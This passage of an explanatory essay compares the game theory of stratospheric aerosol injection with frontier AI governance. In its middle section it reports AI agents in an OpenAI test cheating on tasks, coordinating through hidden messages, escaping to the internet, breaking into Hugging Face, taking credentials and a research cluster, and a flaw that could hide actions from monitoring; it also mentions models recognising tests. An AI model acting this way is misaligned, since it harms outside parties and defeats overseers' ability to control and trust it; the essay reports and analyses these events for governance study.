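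The existing members may not want to admit others. In 2013 Katharine Ricke, Juan Moreno-Cruz and Ken Caldeira used climate-model results to study coalitions of regions that would set the world's temperature together. They found that members had an incentive to keep their coalition as small as possible, provided it was powerful enough to deploy, because each newcomer that preferred a different temperature would move the target away from what the existing members wanted. Members of an emissions treaty, by contrast, want others to join and share the work of cutting emissions.

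In the example, if A and B joined C, D and E, cooling would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 °C and the three existing members would lose a total of 0.225. A and B would save 0.45, so they could compensate the members for admitting them. If they were too poor to pay, the members would have no reason to admit them. A promise to expand is therefore unreliable if current members can decide later whether to keep it. The founding agreement would have to specify who may join and on what terms.

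The Antarctic Treaty does this. Twelve countries signed it in 1959, and any UN member can join, but a newcomer takes part in decisions only after doing substantial research in Antarctica, for example by setting up a station. Copying that rule for SAI would be risky. If a country had to run an SAI programme to get a vote, governments that wanted only to limit SAI would have a reason to develop it.

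### Whether the members would stay

Economists usually call an agreement stable if no member would gain by leaving while the others carried on. The agreement among C, D and E fails this test if any bloc can deploy on its own. If C left, D and E would choose 0.8 °C, and C would lose 0.225. D could leave, raise cooling to 0.8 °C and lose nothing. E could leave, raise it to 1.5 °C and also lose nothing. All three would therefore stay only if their combined loss under the agreement were at most 0.225. It is 0.325, so however side payments divide it, at least one of them would do better outside.

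An agreement between D and E alone passes easily, because D would lose 0.525 without it and E nothing, while their combined loss inside it is only 0.175. No agreement with more than two members passes, and every stable pair includes E. This result differs from the earlier finding that A and B could afford to pay E, D and C to hold back, because A and B were then comparing the deal with 1.5 °C of cooling. Here, each of them can leave and hope that the others keep paying.

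That hope is often unrealistic, since one departure may lead to another. Suppose B, C, D and E have an agreement under which their losses total 0.55. B would lose at most 0.225 if it left and the others carried on. But an agreement among the remaining three would be unstable, as before. If it then shrank to a pair and cooling rose to 0.8 °C, B would lose 0.45 and C would lose 0.225, a total of 0.675. This is more than the 0.55 that all four lose inside the agreement, so side payments can now keep all of them in it.

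Economists call players farsighted if they judge a move by where it will eventually lead. The countries in Heyen and Lehtomaa's model are farsighted in this sense, and accept temporary losses to build a majority against the free driver. But foresight still can't hold all five blocs together, because A knows the other four would carry on without it. Foresight protects an agreement when each member expects it to collapse if that member leaves, which favours agreements that need every member.

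The compensation a bloc would accept for restraint depends on how risky it believes deployment to be. Suppose every bloc comes to fear side effects worth 0.2 per degree, on top of the losses already counted. E's gain from each degree falls from 0.25 to 0.05, so it would now accept 0.035 instead of 0.175 to stop at 0.8 °C. If the feared harm rose above 0.25 per degree, E wouldn't deploy at all. If only D believed in the side effects, D would be willing to pay more, but E would still ask for at least 0.175. Research that reassured E about SAI could therefore make an agreement more expensive, even if it made deployment safer.

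### Detecting a breach and punishing it

Members could easily detect a large breach. At the Royal Society's figure of about 1,800 flights a day per degree, E would need about 1,800 extra daily flights to go from 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Satellites and ground-based lasers can also measure the particles. By 2024 the US weather and ocean agency, NOAA, was launching balloons with particle counters from several countries, partly to detect unannounced releases.

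Small breaches would be harder to detect. If members were already flying 900 times a day to produce 0.5 °C of cooling, an extra 5 per cent would mean 45 more flights a day and about 0.025 °C more cooling. Volcanic eruptions and ordinary measurement error could hide that change, and it would be hard to tell whose aircraft had released the extra particles. The breach would also do little harm unless it continued to grow. The more serious gap comes before deployment. Inspectors could count flights and sample cargoes, but they couldn't tell from a high-altitude aircraft's design whether it was meant for weather research, spying or SAI.

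Once members have found a breach, the most obvious way to punish it is with trade sanctions. The four other blocs have plenty of reason to use them. Keeping E at 0.5 °C instead of 1.5 °C would spare the four a total loss of 2.7, while E would gain only 0.25 by breaking the limit. Suppose each of the four can impose a loss of 0.08 on E by cutting trade, and loses 0.04 itself by doing so. Together they impose a loss of 0.32, which is enough to deter E. If one of them keeps trading, E's loss falls to 0.24 and it goes ahead. The other three are then losing trade to sanctions that don't work, and they will be tempted to drop them.

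A single large trading partner can undo trade sanctions against a free driver. After Western countries restricted imports of Russian oil in response to the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia sold much more of it to India and China. An agreement confined to states able to deploy SAI may leave out the countries whose trade a free driver depends on. Those countries could help enforce the agreement without having a say over the level of cooling, but they would probably ask for one.

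### Undoing another country's cooling

Counter-geoengineering would cancel a free driver's cooling, a more direct response than sanctions. Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019) describe two forms in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*. A country could neutralise the cooling particles, for instance by injecting a base to counteract sulfates or by making the particles clump together and fall sooner. Or it could add something that warms the planet, such as greenhouse gases or specially designed particles. Neither technology existed when they wrote, and either would have to be effective at a reasonable cost to be useful.

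In the laboratory game described earlier, the power to reverse cooling lowered the average level but wasted most of the possible gains. Ansink and Weikard found that the same power could hold an agreement together. Heyen and colleagues show how both can be true. Their basic model has two countries. One is hotter and wants more cooling, and the other is milder and wants less. A country with ideal point x that contributes g to total cooling y loses

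(b/2)(x − y)² + (c/2)g²

where b measures how much it cares about the climate and c how expensive intervention is. A negative g means warming. The countries can sign a treaty to deploy together at the level that is best for the two combined, sign a moratorium on both cooling and warming, or act separately. There are no side payments. A treaty takes effect only if both countries prefer it to acting separately.

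For illustration, Heyen and colleagues set b at twice c and the average ideal point at 2 °C of cooling. A country acting separately then closes two-thirds of the gap between what it wants and what the other country provides. Suppose the hotter country wants 2.8 °C, the milder one wants 1.2 °C, and only cooling is possible. The hotter country then provides about 1.87 °C, and the milder one provides none because it already gets more cooling than it wants.

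If the milder country can also warm the planet, it will, since the first small amount costs almost nothing. The hotter country responds by cooling more, which gives the milder one reason to add more warming. They end up with 2.4 °C of cooling and 0.8 °C of warming, a net cooling of 1.6 °C. The table gives the losses for b = 2 and c = 1.

| Outcome | Net cooling (°C) | Hotter country's loss | Milder country's loss | Total |
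|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free driving | 1.87 | 2.61 | 0.44 | 3.06 |
| Clash | 1.60 | 4.32 | 0.48 | 4.80 |
| Joint deployment | 1.78 | 1.44 | 0.73 | 2.17 |
| Moratorium | 0 | 7.84 | 1.44 | 9.28 |

Both countries lose more in the clash than under free driving. The hotter country would sign a treaty for joint deployment to avoid the clash, but the milder one refuses because it would have to pay half the cost of cooling. If the hotter country paid it 0.25, the milder one would sign and both would be better off. The clash in this case occurs partly because the model leaves out side payments.

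The outcome depends on how far the two countries' wishes differ. With the same illustrative values, the formulas give the following results.

| Gap between ideal points (°C) | If countries can only cool | If they can also warm | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Both cool, usually separately | The same | None |
| 0.8 to 1.9 | Free driving | Clash | Worse |
| 1.9 to 2.0 | Free driving | Joint deployment | Better |
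| 2.0 to 3.6 | Joint deployment | Joint deployment | None |
| 3.6 to 4.0 | Joint deployment | Moratorium | Worse |
| 4.0 to 5.6 | Free driving | Moratorium | Worse |
| Above 5.6 | Free driving | Moratorium | Better |

When the gap between the two countries is moderate, the milder one isn't harmed enough to accept a treaty, so the hotter country cools the planet while the milder one warms it. As the gap widens, this contest becomes so expensive that both would rather cooperate. The hotter country would never accept a moratorium if the milder one couldn't counteract its cooling, but when the milder one can, the hotter country may prefer no cooling at all to an endless contest.

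On these numbers, counter-geoengineering improves outcomes only in a very narrow range, where the countries want radically different climates. This result depends heavily on an assumption about which treaty the countries choose. For gaps above 3.6 °C, both would accept either treaty, but the hotter country prefers joint deployment and the milder one prefers a moratorium. Heyen and colleagues assume that the countries then adopt the moratorium, because doing nothing is the natural default. If they adopted joint deployment instead, counter-geoengineering would do no harm at any gap above 1.9 °C, and it would end free driving at any gap above 4.0 °C.

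So the case for developing a warming technology as a deterrent is weak unless governments have already agreed on the goal of negotiations. The technology would also change which states an agreement has to include. In the original example, bloc A has no influence over E. If A could warm the planet, its restraint would matter as much as E's, so an agreement among only the states able to cool the planet would no longer be enough.

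### Companies that could equip a new free driver

The number of states able to deploy SAI may also grow because companies sell them the means. Stardust, whose employees helped write the proposal for measuring sunlight described earlier, is the best funded of these companies. Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that two nuclear physicists and a former chief scientist of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission founded it in 2023. In October 2025 it announced raising $60 million, on top of an earlier $15 million. Co-founder Yanai Yedvab told Marcus that the company wants governments to have the option ready if they need it, because waiting a decade to start the engineering would be irresponsible.

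That is enough money to develop particles and equipment but far too little to cool the planet. At a few tens of billions of dollars a year per degree, even a tenth of a degree would cost billions every year. A company would need a government to pay for the cooling and to provide airfields and airspace. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's similar finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the global temperature.

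Companies could still weaken a small agreement by selling the ability to deploy to states outside it. A hot country with money but no aerospace industry might buy a system that it would otherwise take decades to build. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, argues that states and companies increasingly approach geoengineering as a source of strategic advantage, and a company with investors to repay has reason to look for customers among such states.

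In 1987 seven rich democracies agreed on common limits for exports of missiles and their parts, and the group has since grown to 35 countries. Members of an SAI agreement could likewise license companies on their territory and refuse to export aircraft equipment or particles to outsiders. This would slow the spread of the technology, but outsiders would also see it as an attempt by the members to keep control for themselves.

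A company can also cause trouble on a much smaller scale. In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons over Mexico without asking permission. They carried far too little sulfur dioxide to have a measurable effect on temperature. In January 2023, a few weeks after the release became public, the Mexican government announced that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments. A government might react more sharply if it suspected that a foreign company was working for a rival state.

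### A simulated negotiation in London

A role-play at Queen Mary University of London centred on this kind of suspicion. Wired reported on it in October 2026, and Chip.pl's *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi. W symulacjach doprowadziło to do wojny* (2026) summarised the report in Polish. Scientists, military officers, former officials and international relations specialists played the United States, China and other governments, along with campaign groups, Indigenous peoples and technology companies. They negotiated in three rounds, set in the present, 2027 and 2028.

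In the first round, the American and Chinese teams rejected any rule that might limit their own research or give the other side a technical lead. After the players heard about suspicious research flights and possible technical cooperation between rivals, the talks turned into accusations and the teams walked out. Some of the suspicions were false, but delegations left convinced that their rivals had secret programmes.

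News of climate disasters in the later rounds barely changed anyone's position. The teams often ignored the scientific experts, and a fictional campaign group with fossil-fuel funding made cooperation harder while claiming to support independent research. The players never reached an agreement. The Chip.pl article describes no war, although part of its headline translates as "in simulations it led to war".

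The simulation is useful evidence about how talks could fail. The economic models assume that countries know what the others want and see what they do, but the teams in London had partial information and assumed the worst about what they didn't know. If real governments did the same, each might start a programme to avoid falling behind, and a small agreement among the most capable states would bring together the governments with the most reason to suspect one another. Early disclosure of flights and research budgets might therefore help more at first than a limit on cooling that nobody yet wants to exceed.

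But one simulation can't show how likely failure is. The organisers wrote the suspicious flights into the story and chose when players heard about them. The players didn't have to face voters, pay for sanctions or live with a failed monsoon, and someone asked to play a great power may act more stubbornly than its diplomats would. No comparison group received the same story without the flights. The organisers said the exercise was not a forecast.

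Notes and photographs often fail to capture everything that happened in such games, Green (2021) writes in *How I learned to stop worrying and love climate change and geo-politics*, drawing on his experience of designing them. In a large game, so much happens at once that no one person can follow it all. He found online games easier to reconstruct because they leave a digital record.

Repeating a game with different players would show whether its result depends on who plays. Common Dreams' *Experts Who War-Gamed Ocean Current System Collapse* reports that researchers studying a possible collapse of Atlantic Ocean currents held their exercise in Washington, London, Helsinki, Reykjavik and Vienna. They too called it a "what-if scenario" and not a prediction. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) provides four scenarios set in 2036, with a guide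 to help policymakers look for weaknesses in their plans. Role-play can also test a particular rule. For a minilateral agreement, a fairly direct test would give some groups a disclosure rule and others none, then compare how often the talks collapsed.

### Who gave them the right?

Even a small agreement that worked would face the objection, on principle, that a handful of powerful states would decide the temperature for everyone, including the people most exposed to a mistake. Biermann and colleagues already expect powerful countries to dominate any global institution for SAI, and a minilateral agreement would formalise that domination by limiting membership to them. Excluded countries could also respond by refusing airspace, imposing sanctions or supporting a rival programme.

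Defenders of the agreement can answer that the excluded countries would do even worse without it. A loses 0.375 when C, D and E cooperate, compared with 1.125 when E acts alone. This is a good reply if E is about to deploy. If it isn't, the fair comparison is with no deployment, under which A loses nothing. The members could then use the threat of a free driver to justify a programme they wanted anyway.

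A better reply is to distinguish agreements to hold back from agreements to deploy. Governments don't usually need the world's permission to limit their own behaviour. If D and E promised each other not to deploy until a much wider group had approved, A would have little to complain about. But D and E do best at 0.8 °C and would be handing the decision to countries that want less. They might accept this while SAI is untested and neither is ready to use it, since each would give up little and gain some assurance that the other would hold back. They would lose interest in the promise as the technology improved.

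Wider membership could also build legitimacy over time, as it did to some extent in Antarctica. In 1982 Malaysia's prime minister told the UN General Assembly that Antarctica belonged to the whole world, not to the countries that had claimed it or reached it first. The treaty's voting members kept control but gave votes to India and Brazil in 1983 and to China in 1985. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011 as a non-voting member. Exclusion did Malaysia little harm in the meantime, whereas a country that waited thirty years for a say over SAI would spend those years in a climate chosen by others.

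## Whether frontier AI deployment is a free-driver problem

Voting rules, payments and small agreements might restrain SAI partly because the problem has a simple structure. One state can set the level of cooling for everyone at little cost, and each state has a preferred level. Frontier AI is similar in some ways, since a company can train or release a model without asking the people it might harm, and the harm can reach far beyond its customers. But AI companies also expect to make money from their models and respond to their competitors, and no single model sets the risk for everyone.

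### The conditions compared

| Condition | SAI | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the actor | Low compared with the effect, with no income from sales | High, but customers may more than repay it |
| Harm to others | Falls on countries that want less cooling | Can fall on people who have no dealings with the developer |
| Actors able to go ahead alone | A few states | Several companies, in more than one country |
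| One shared level | Roughly, yes | Usually not |
| Preferences with a fixed peak | Roughly, yes | No, they shift with what rivals do |
| Reversibility | Cooling fades if flights stop, with a risk of termination shock | Developers can switch off models they host but can't recall published ones |
| Visibility | Easy to detect at any useful scale | Outsiders rarely see training or internal tests |

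An article from LSE suggests that even a billionaire could pay for stratospheric aerosol injection, although few could sustain it for long at tens of billions of dollars a year per degree of cooling. Frontier AI costs a lot to develop, but the developer hopes to earn the money back, so it can have a stronger reason to go ahead than a free driver has. Neither has to take the harm to other people into account.

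Solar geoengineering and frontier AI are both beyond the reach of most governments and companies, but frontier AI is probably within reach of more actors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a world in which a "sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI. He heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

### The July breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that can run commands and use tools to work through a task. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards and meant to keep the agents off the internet.

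According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, used it to reach the internet, and searched other companies' systems for help.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the records and warn that these tools were often unreliable.

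The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also used systems and accounts belonging to customers of two other services. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations by late October about unauthorised activity by its agents, not all of it part of this attack.

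Hugging Face had no say in the test, much as bloc A has no say when E deploys SAI. But OpenAI did not want the break-in, whereas E wants the cooling it imposes. Economists would call the damage an ordinary negative externality, meaning harm to outsiders. It is more like a factory fire that spreads next door than like free driving. Asking OpenAI how much risk it preferred would not have revealed the danger, because its managers didn't know what the agents were doing.

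The model responsible for most of the attack was for internal research, and OpenAI never planned to release it. A rule that applied only to the release of new models would therefore not have covered the breach.

The breach was also much harder to see than an SAI programme would be. In late May an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the same kind of test but advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that the intruder was its own agents until 20 July.

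Better monitoring could narrow this gap. OpenAI says its system for checking models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running on these tests. In October METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. Other governments could count SAI flights without the deploying state's help, whereas outsiders can learn about an internal AI test only if the developer gives them access or the damage reaches them.

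### Why a race has no ideal point

A state that deploys SAI cools the climate for everyone, whereas an AI developer gains customers and investors that it may lose to competitors if it slows down. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and investors soon valued the company at about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause could put some of that value at risk.

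In the model Weitzman used, a free driver does less geoengineering when other states do more, because it only has to supply the rest of the cooling it wants. But in an AI race, a developer that sees a rival speeding up has reason to speed up too.

States' choices about SAI affect one another in other ways. McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues show that countries threatened by a free driver may cut their emissions further so that it wants less SAI. Those cuts reduce deployment, whereas one competitor's progress in AI tends to push the others to advance too.

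Suppose two AI developers each decide whether to pause training for a year. The table shows what one of them gains, and the other faces the same choice.

| Own decision | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 5 | 0 |
| Continue | 4 | 2 |

If its rival pauses, the developer gets 5 from pausing and 4 from continuing. If its rival continues, it gets nothing from pausing and 2 from continuing. The developer does best by matching its rival, so it has no fixed ideal point to report to an assembly. Both could pause if each were confident that the other would, or both could continue because neither had that confidence.

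If continuing alone were worth 6 instead of 4, each developer would continue whatever the other did, although both would be better off if both paused. That is a free-rider problem, because each would prefer that only the other paused. The philosopher Juvshik took this view of AI in 2023 in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, after thousands of researchers and technology leaders had called for a pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. He concluded that the problem pointed to regulation.

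Amodei agrees that commercial competition can create a race to the bottom, but he thinks a careful company can also start a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in them. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

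Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's effort to stay in front also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he doubts that spreading them is worth the extra speed. Amodei and Zvi disagree about whether competition does more good than harm, but both expect companies to react to one another, whereas a free driver would act in much the same way without rivals.

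### Restraint with and without rivals

After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, and OpenAI said its work on safeguards had caused significant cost and delay. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models, this time until 1 October.

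OpenAI had selfish reasons for caution as well as a duty to outsiders. In July its agents had also gained full control of one of its own research clusters, so part of the danger fell on the company. In the five-bloc example, E has no such selfish reason for caution, because the cooling it chooses does not harm it.

The pauses were also short. OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make safety decisions without knowing its rivals' standards. In the two-developer example, that uncertainty alone could stop both developers from pausing.

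Anthropic had already made its restraint depend more openly on competitors. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards a model would need at each level of capability. The policy included a commitment to pause if development outran the safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February and has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

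The original commitment may have been weaker than it looked. An Anthropic author who had pushed for the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. The author accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

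Anthropic has since taken further steps, although the appendix on competitors remains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. In October it promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On 30 November it announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. It also moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, and it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research future ones.

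Amodei said that no incident had prompted the six-week training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work was behind schedule. Anthropic did not wait for its rivals to do the same, so companies have some freedom to hold back despite competition. But a six-week delay is much easier to accept than an open-ended pause, and Amodei also wants laws to govern the pace of the whole industry.

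### Many systems and many settings

With SAI, the five blocs share one level of cooling, at least in the simple model, whereas AI developers run many AI models, each with its own abilities and safeguards. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported cases since July in which models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some of the models reached the internet and broke into websites, so far without major consequences.

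These risks add up across developers. Suppose ten developers each independently have a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is about 18 per cent. If one developer is more reckless and has a 10 per cent chance, the total rises to 25 per cent. Stopping that developer would reduce it only to 17 per cent. By comparison, if E held back and D set cooling at its own ideal point, the total loss among the five blocs would fall by more than half.

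One developer could still dominate the risk if it were far more reckless than the rest. If each of the other nine had only a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident, the total risk would be about 11 per cent, and stopping the reckless developer would cut it to under 1 per cent. This case is closer to free driving because one actor largely determines the danger to everyone. But the danger would still be a side effect of what the developer wanted, and it might reduce that danger by improving its safeguards without giving up the product.

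Even a single model's risk depends on the safeguards around it. After the breach, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that it uses for ChatGPT customers, and found that they could make attacks on computer infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. A limit on models' capabilities would therefore leave out much of what determines their risk, and two governments could accept the same limit while disagreeing about the safeguards. With SAI, governments also have to argue about where the aircraft fly, but all the flights contribute to one global temperature.

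### Training, hosted deployment and open weights

A developer decides separately whether to train a model, whether to host it for customers, and whether to publish its weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. These decisions resemble free driving to different degrees.

Training is mostly a race because it is expensive, the developer expects to profit, and each company's plans depend on its rivals' progress. A developer can usually stop training and restrict access to the model. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the internal model behind the breach and moved its weights to restricted storage. These steps could keep the model from doing more damage, though they could not undo the intrusion.

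Training could become more like free driving if AI began to build its own successors without human help. The first company to reach that point might gain so much power, or lose control so completely, that its choice would determine the outcome for everyone. Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to help prevent this. The companies would still be racing, though, because each would have a reason to go faster if it feared that another would get there first.

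Hosted deployment fits the free-driver model poorly. The developer keeps the AI model's weights on computers it controls and lets customers use the model over the internet. It can monitor customers, refuse dangerous requests, add safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer may still harm people who never agreed to the risk, but it can correct many mistakes. One company's hosted model also doesn't prevent another company from running its own more safely.

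Publishing the weights of a model more capable than any already public comes closest to free driving. Anyone can then copy the model, run it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Publication costs little once the model exists, although the developer may give up some sales. Suppose five developers each have a model with a capability score of 90, and they think the best public model should score no more than 20, 40, 50, 60 and 90 respectively. If the developer that prefers 90 publishes its model, the public level becomes 90 whatever the other four want, and nobody can lower it. A later release at 60 would add little.

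Public weights also fit Weitzman's description of something good for some people and bad for others. Researchers, small companies and countries without frontier developers gain a powerful model they can adapt, but people whose computers come under attack may lose. If developers want the same things but disagree about the danger, the unilateralist's curse makes release too likely, because the most optimistic developer decides for everyone.

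Even here, the match is imperfect, because a company's preferred level of deployment can depend on competition. For example, it may publish its weights to win users from a rival that charges for access. The harm also depends on how well people protect themselves. After a release, software companies could fix the flaws the model could exploit, although other flaws might remain. This is a little like the counter-geoengineering that Heyen and colleagues studied, because it would offset some of the effects without stopping the original deployment. But better defences can be useful to everyone, whereas warming the planet to cancel someone else's cooling would harm the countries that wanted it cooler.

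Holding back may also only delay the outcome. In August OpenAI predicted that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon match the abilities behind the July breach. If another developer will publish an equally capable model in six months, a company that keeps its own weights private gives others six months to improve their defences. That delay could still help a lot, because attackers couldn't use the published model to exploit flaws that defenders had already fixed.

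## Voting, compensation and agreements for frontier AI

Campaigners, researchers and AI companies have proposed approval votes, compensation and small agreements for frontier AI. Most of these schemes have to restrain a race, and a rule that binds every competitor at once can change what each one wants. In the earlier example of two developers, each wanted to match its rival, so neither had a fixed ideal point. But if a vote binds both, each only has to compare both pausing, worth 5 to it, with both continuing, worth 2. Both would vote to pause, even if continuing alone were worth 6. A race therefore doesn't rule out honest voting, provided the losers obey the result and no important competitor stays outside the vote.

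### A ban with conditions for lifting it

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is the best-known proposal for an approval rule. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental work. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want to ban its development until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

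The two conditions separate a question of fact from a question of what people want. An SAI assembly could do the same by asking scientists to judge the risks before governments voted. But the signatories didn't settle who counts as a scientist, how broad a consensus has to be or how to measure public support. Anyone who wanted to go ahead could claim to have met the conditions, as with the 2010 biodiversity decision.

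The institute's polling found 64 per cent agreement with the Statement and 5 per cent support for the status quo, as Zvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. But the institute was campaigning for the ban, and people may change their minds as they learn what the technology can do.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI in the United States, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Like a permanent ban on SAI, it would stay in place even if the evidence or people's wishes changed, unless Congress repealed it. It would also leave developers in other countries free to continue.

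### Training, internal use and release

An assembly would have to choose which decisions to vote on, since a vote on release alone would not have covered the July breach of Hugging Face. Amodei's November proposals for US law start before release. Common Dreams reports that they include risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and power for the government to block models judged unsafe.

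The threshold should also depend on whether anyone can reverse a mistake. If each opponent loses H from wrongful permission and each supporter loses B from wrongful refusal, Weitzman's reasoning implies that permission should require a share H/(H + B) of the votes. The ratios in the table are invented, but they show how much the threshold could vary.

| Decision | H for each unit of B | Votes needed to permit | Votes needed to halt |
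|---|---|---|---|
| Host a model that the developer can withdraw | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Train a much more capable model and use it internally | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| Publish a model's weights | 9 | 90% | Nobody can halt it |

Publishing a model's weights needs the highest voting threshold because the vote on permission is the only chance to prevent harm. A hosted model is easier to withdraw, but hospitals and businesses may come to depend on it. Stopping it suddenly could then cause harm, a milder version of termination shock, so an assembly might require a notice period except in emergencies.

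A low threshold for halting would also tempt laggards to misreport danger. A country with a quarter of the votes could call a rival's model dangerous just to gain time to catch up. The assembly could reduce this temptation by making every halt apply to all members' frontier training, including the laggard's. The leader would still lose more if its model was closer to making money.

These thresholds are for voters who want different things. Much of the disagreement over AI is about whether a given model is dangerous, and a simple majority of independent, well-informed judges may answer that question better. But AI experts might not be independent enough. If they all relied on the same tests, and a dangerous model could recognise those tests and behave well during them, they would all wrongly judge it safe.

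Test results could replace votes for some decisions. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain work whenever a model fails. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause related work until they had adequate safeguards. One failed test could pause work at several companies, but a developer that expected its model to fail would have reason to test less rigorously. Zvi has a similar worry about the risk reports in Amodei's plan. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's AI law and kept a separate safety policy, and he expects a company could game such reports if it wanted to.

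### Who would hold the votes

In *An international project to develop AGI*, the research organisation Forethought sets out voting shares for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The plan is based on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Members would invest in the project and agree to ban all frontier training outside it. Their votes would depend on how much they invested, and the United States would get 52 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, while major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

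The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone and block any major one. To pass a major decision, it would need almost 15 percentage points more, or nearly a third of the votes held by everyone else. Forethought intends this, arguing that giving other countries influence over only a few decisions makes the project more feasible and keeps it from getting bogged down. How much the vote restrains the United States then depends on which decisions count as major. If starting a larger training run were an ordinary decision, the vote would restrain it very little.

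The other members would have another way to stop a run. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches. If any founder could use them alone, the threshold for halting the project would be much lower than Weitzman's quarter. That would protect a worried minority, but any founder could also threaten a shutdown to get a larger share of the profits. If the founders had to act together, the switches would give them little power beyond their votes.

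Forethought's plan does better on participation than Weitzman's assembly because members receive returns on their investment. Non-members in good standing also receive equity, while countries not in good standing lose all AI-related trade. To help with compliance, the project would encrypt its models' weights and divide them among the founders, so no founder could leave with a working copy. A country with enough chips and engineers could still build its own model, and the threat of losing trade would deter it less if it made its own chips.

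Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists among the project's aims a temporary monopoly that would let it slow down at critical moments, since even pausing for a few months at a time could be very valuable. Another aim is to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence. A 52 per cent share for one country fits that aim badly unless the other members can use their vetoes in practice. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argues only that Intelsat deserves consideration as a model, and doesn't claim that a multilateral project is the right approach.

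Supporters of a moratorium want an agreement that stops the race instead of merging the competitors. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons to draft a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that has long warned about superintelligence, later wrote a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The team describes many of its numerical limits as guesses that need more study. It also suggests leaving such details out of the treaty, as governments did with nuclear inspections, which each country arranges separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

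This would let technical staff update the limits without a new treaty, much as the members of the ozone treaty adjust theirs. But the limits determine how restrictive the treaty is, so whoever set them would hold much of the power. If the United States and China both had to approve every change, the result would depend on the initial limit, because either country could block a change, as any member can under consensus.

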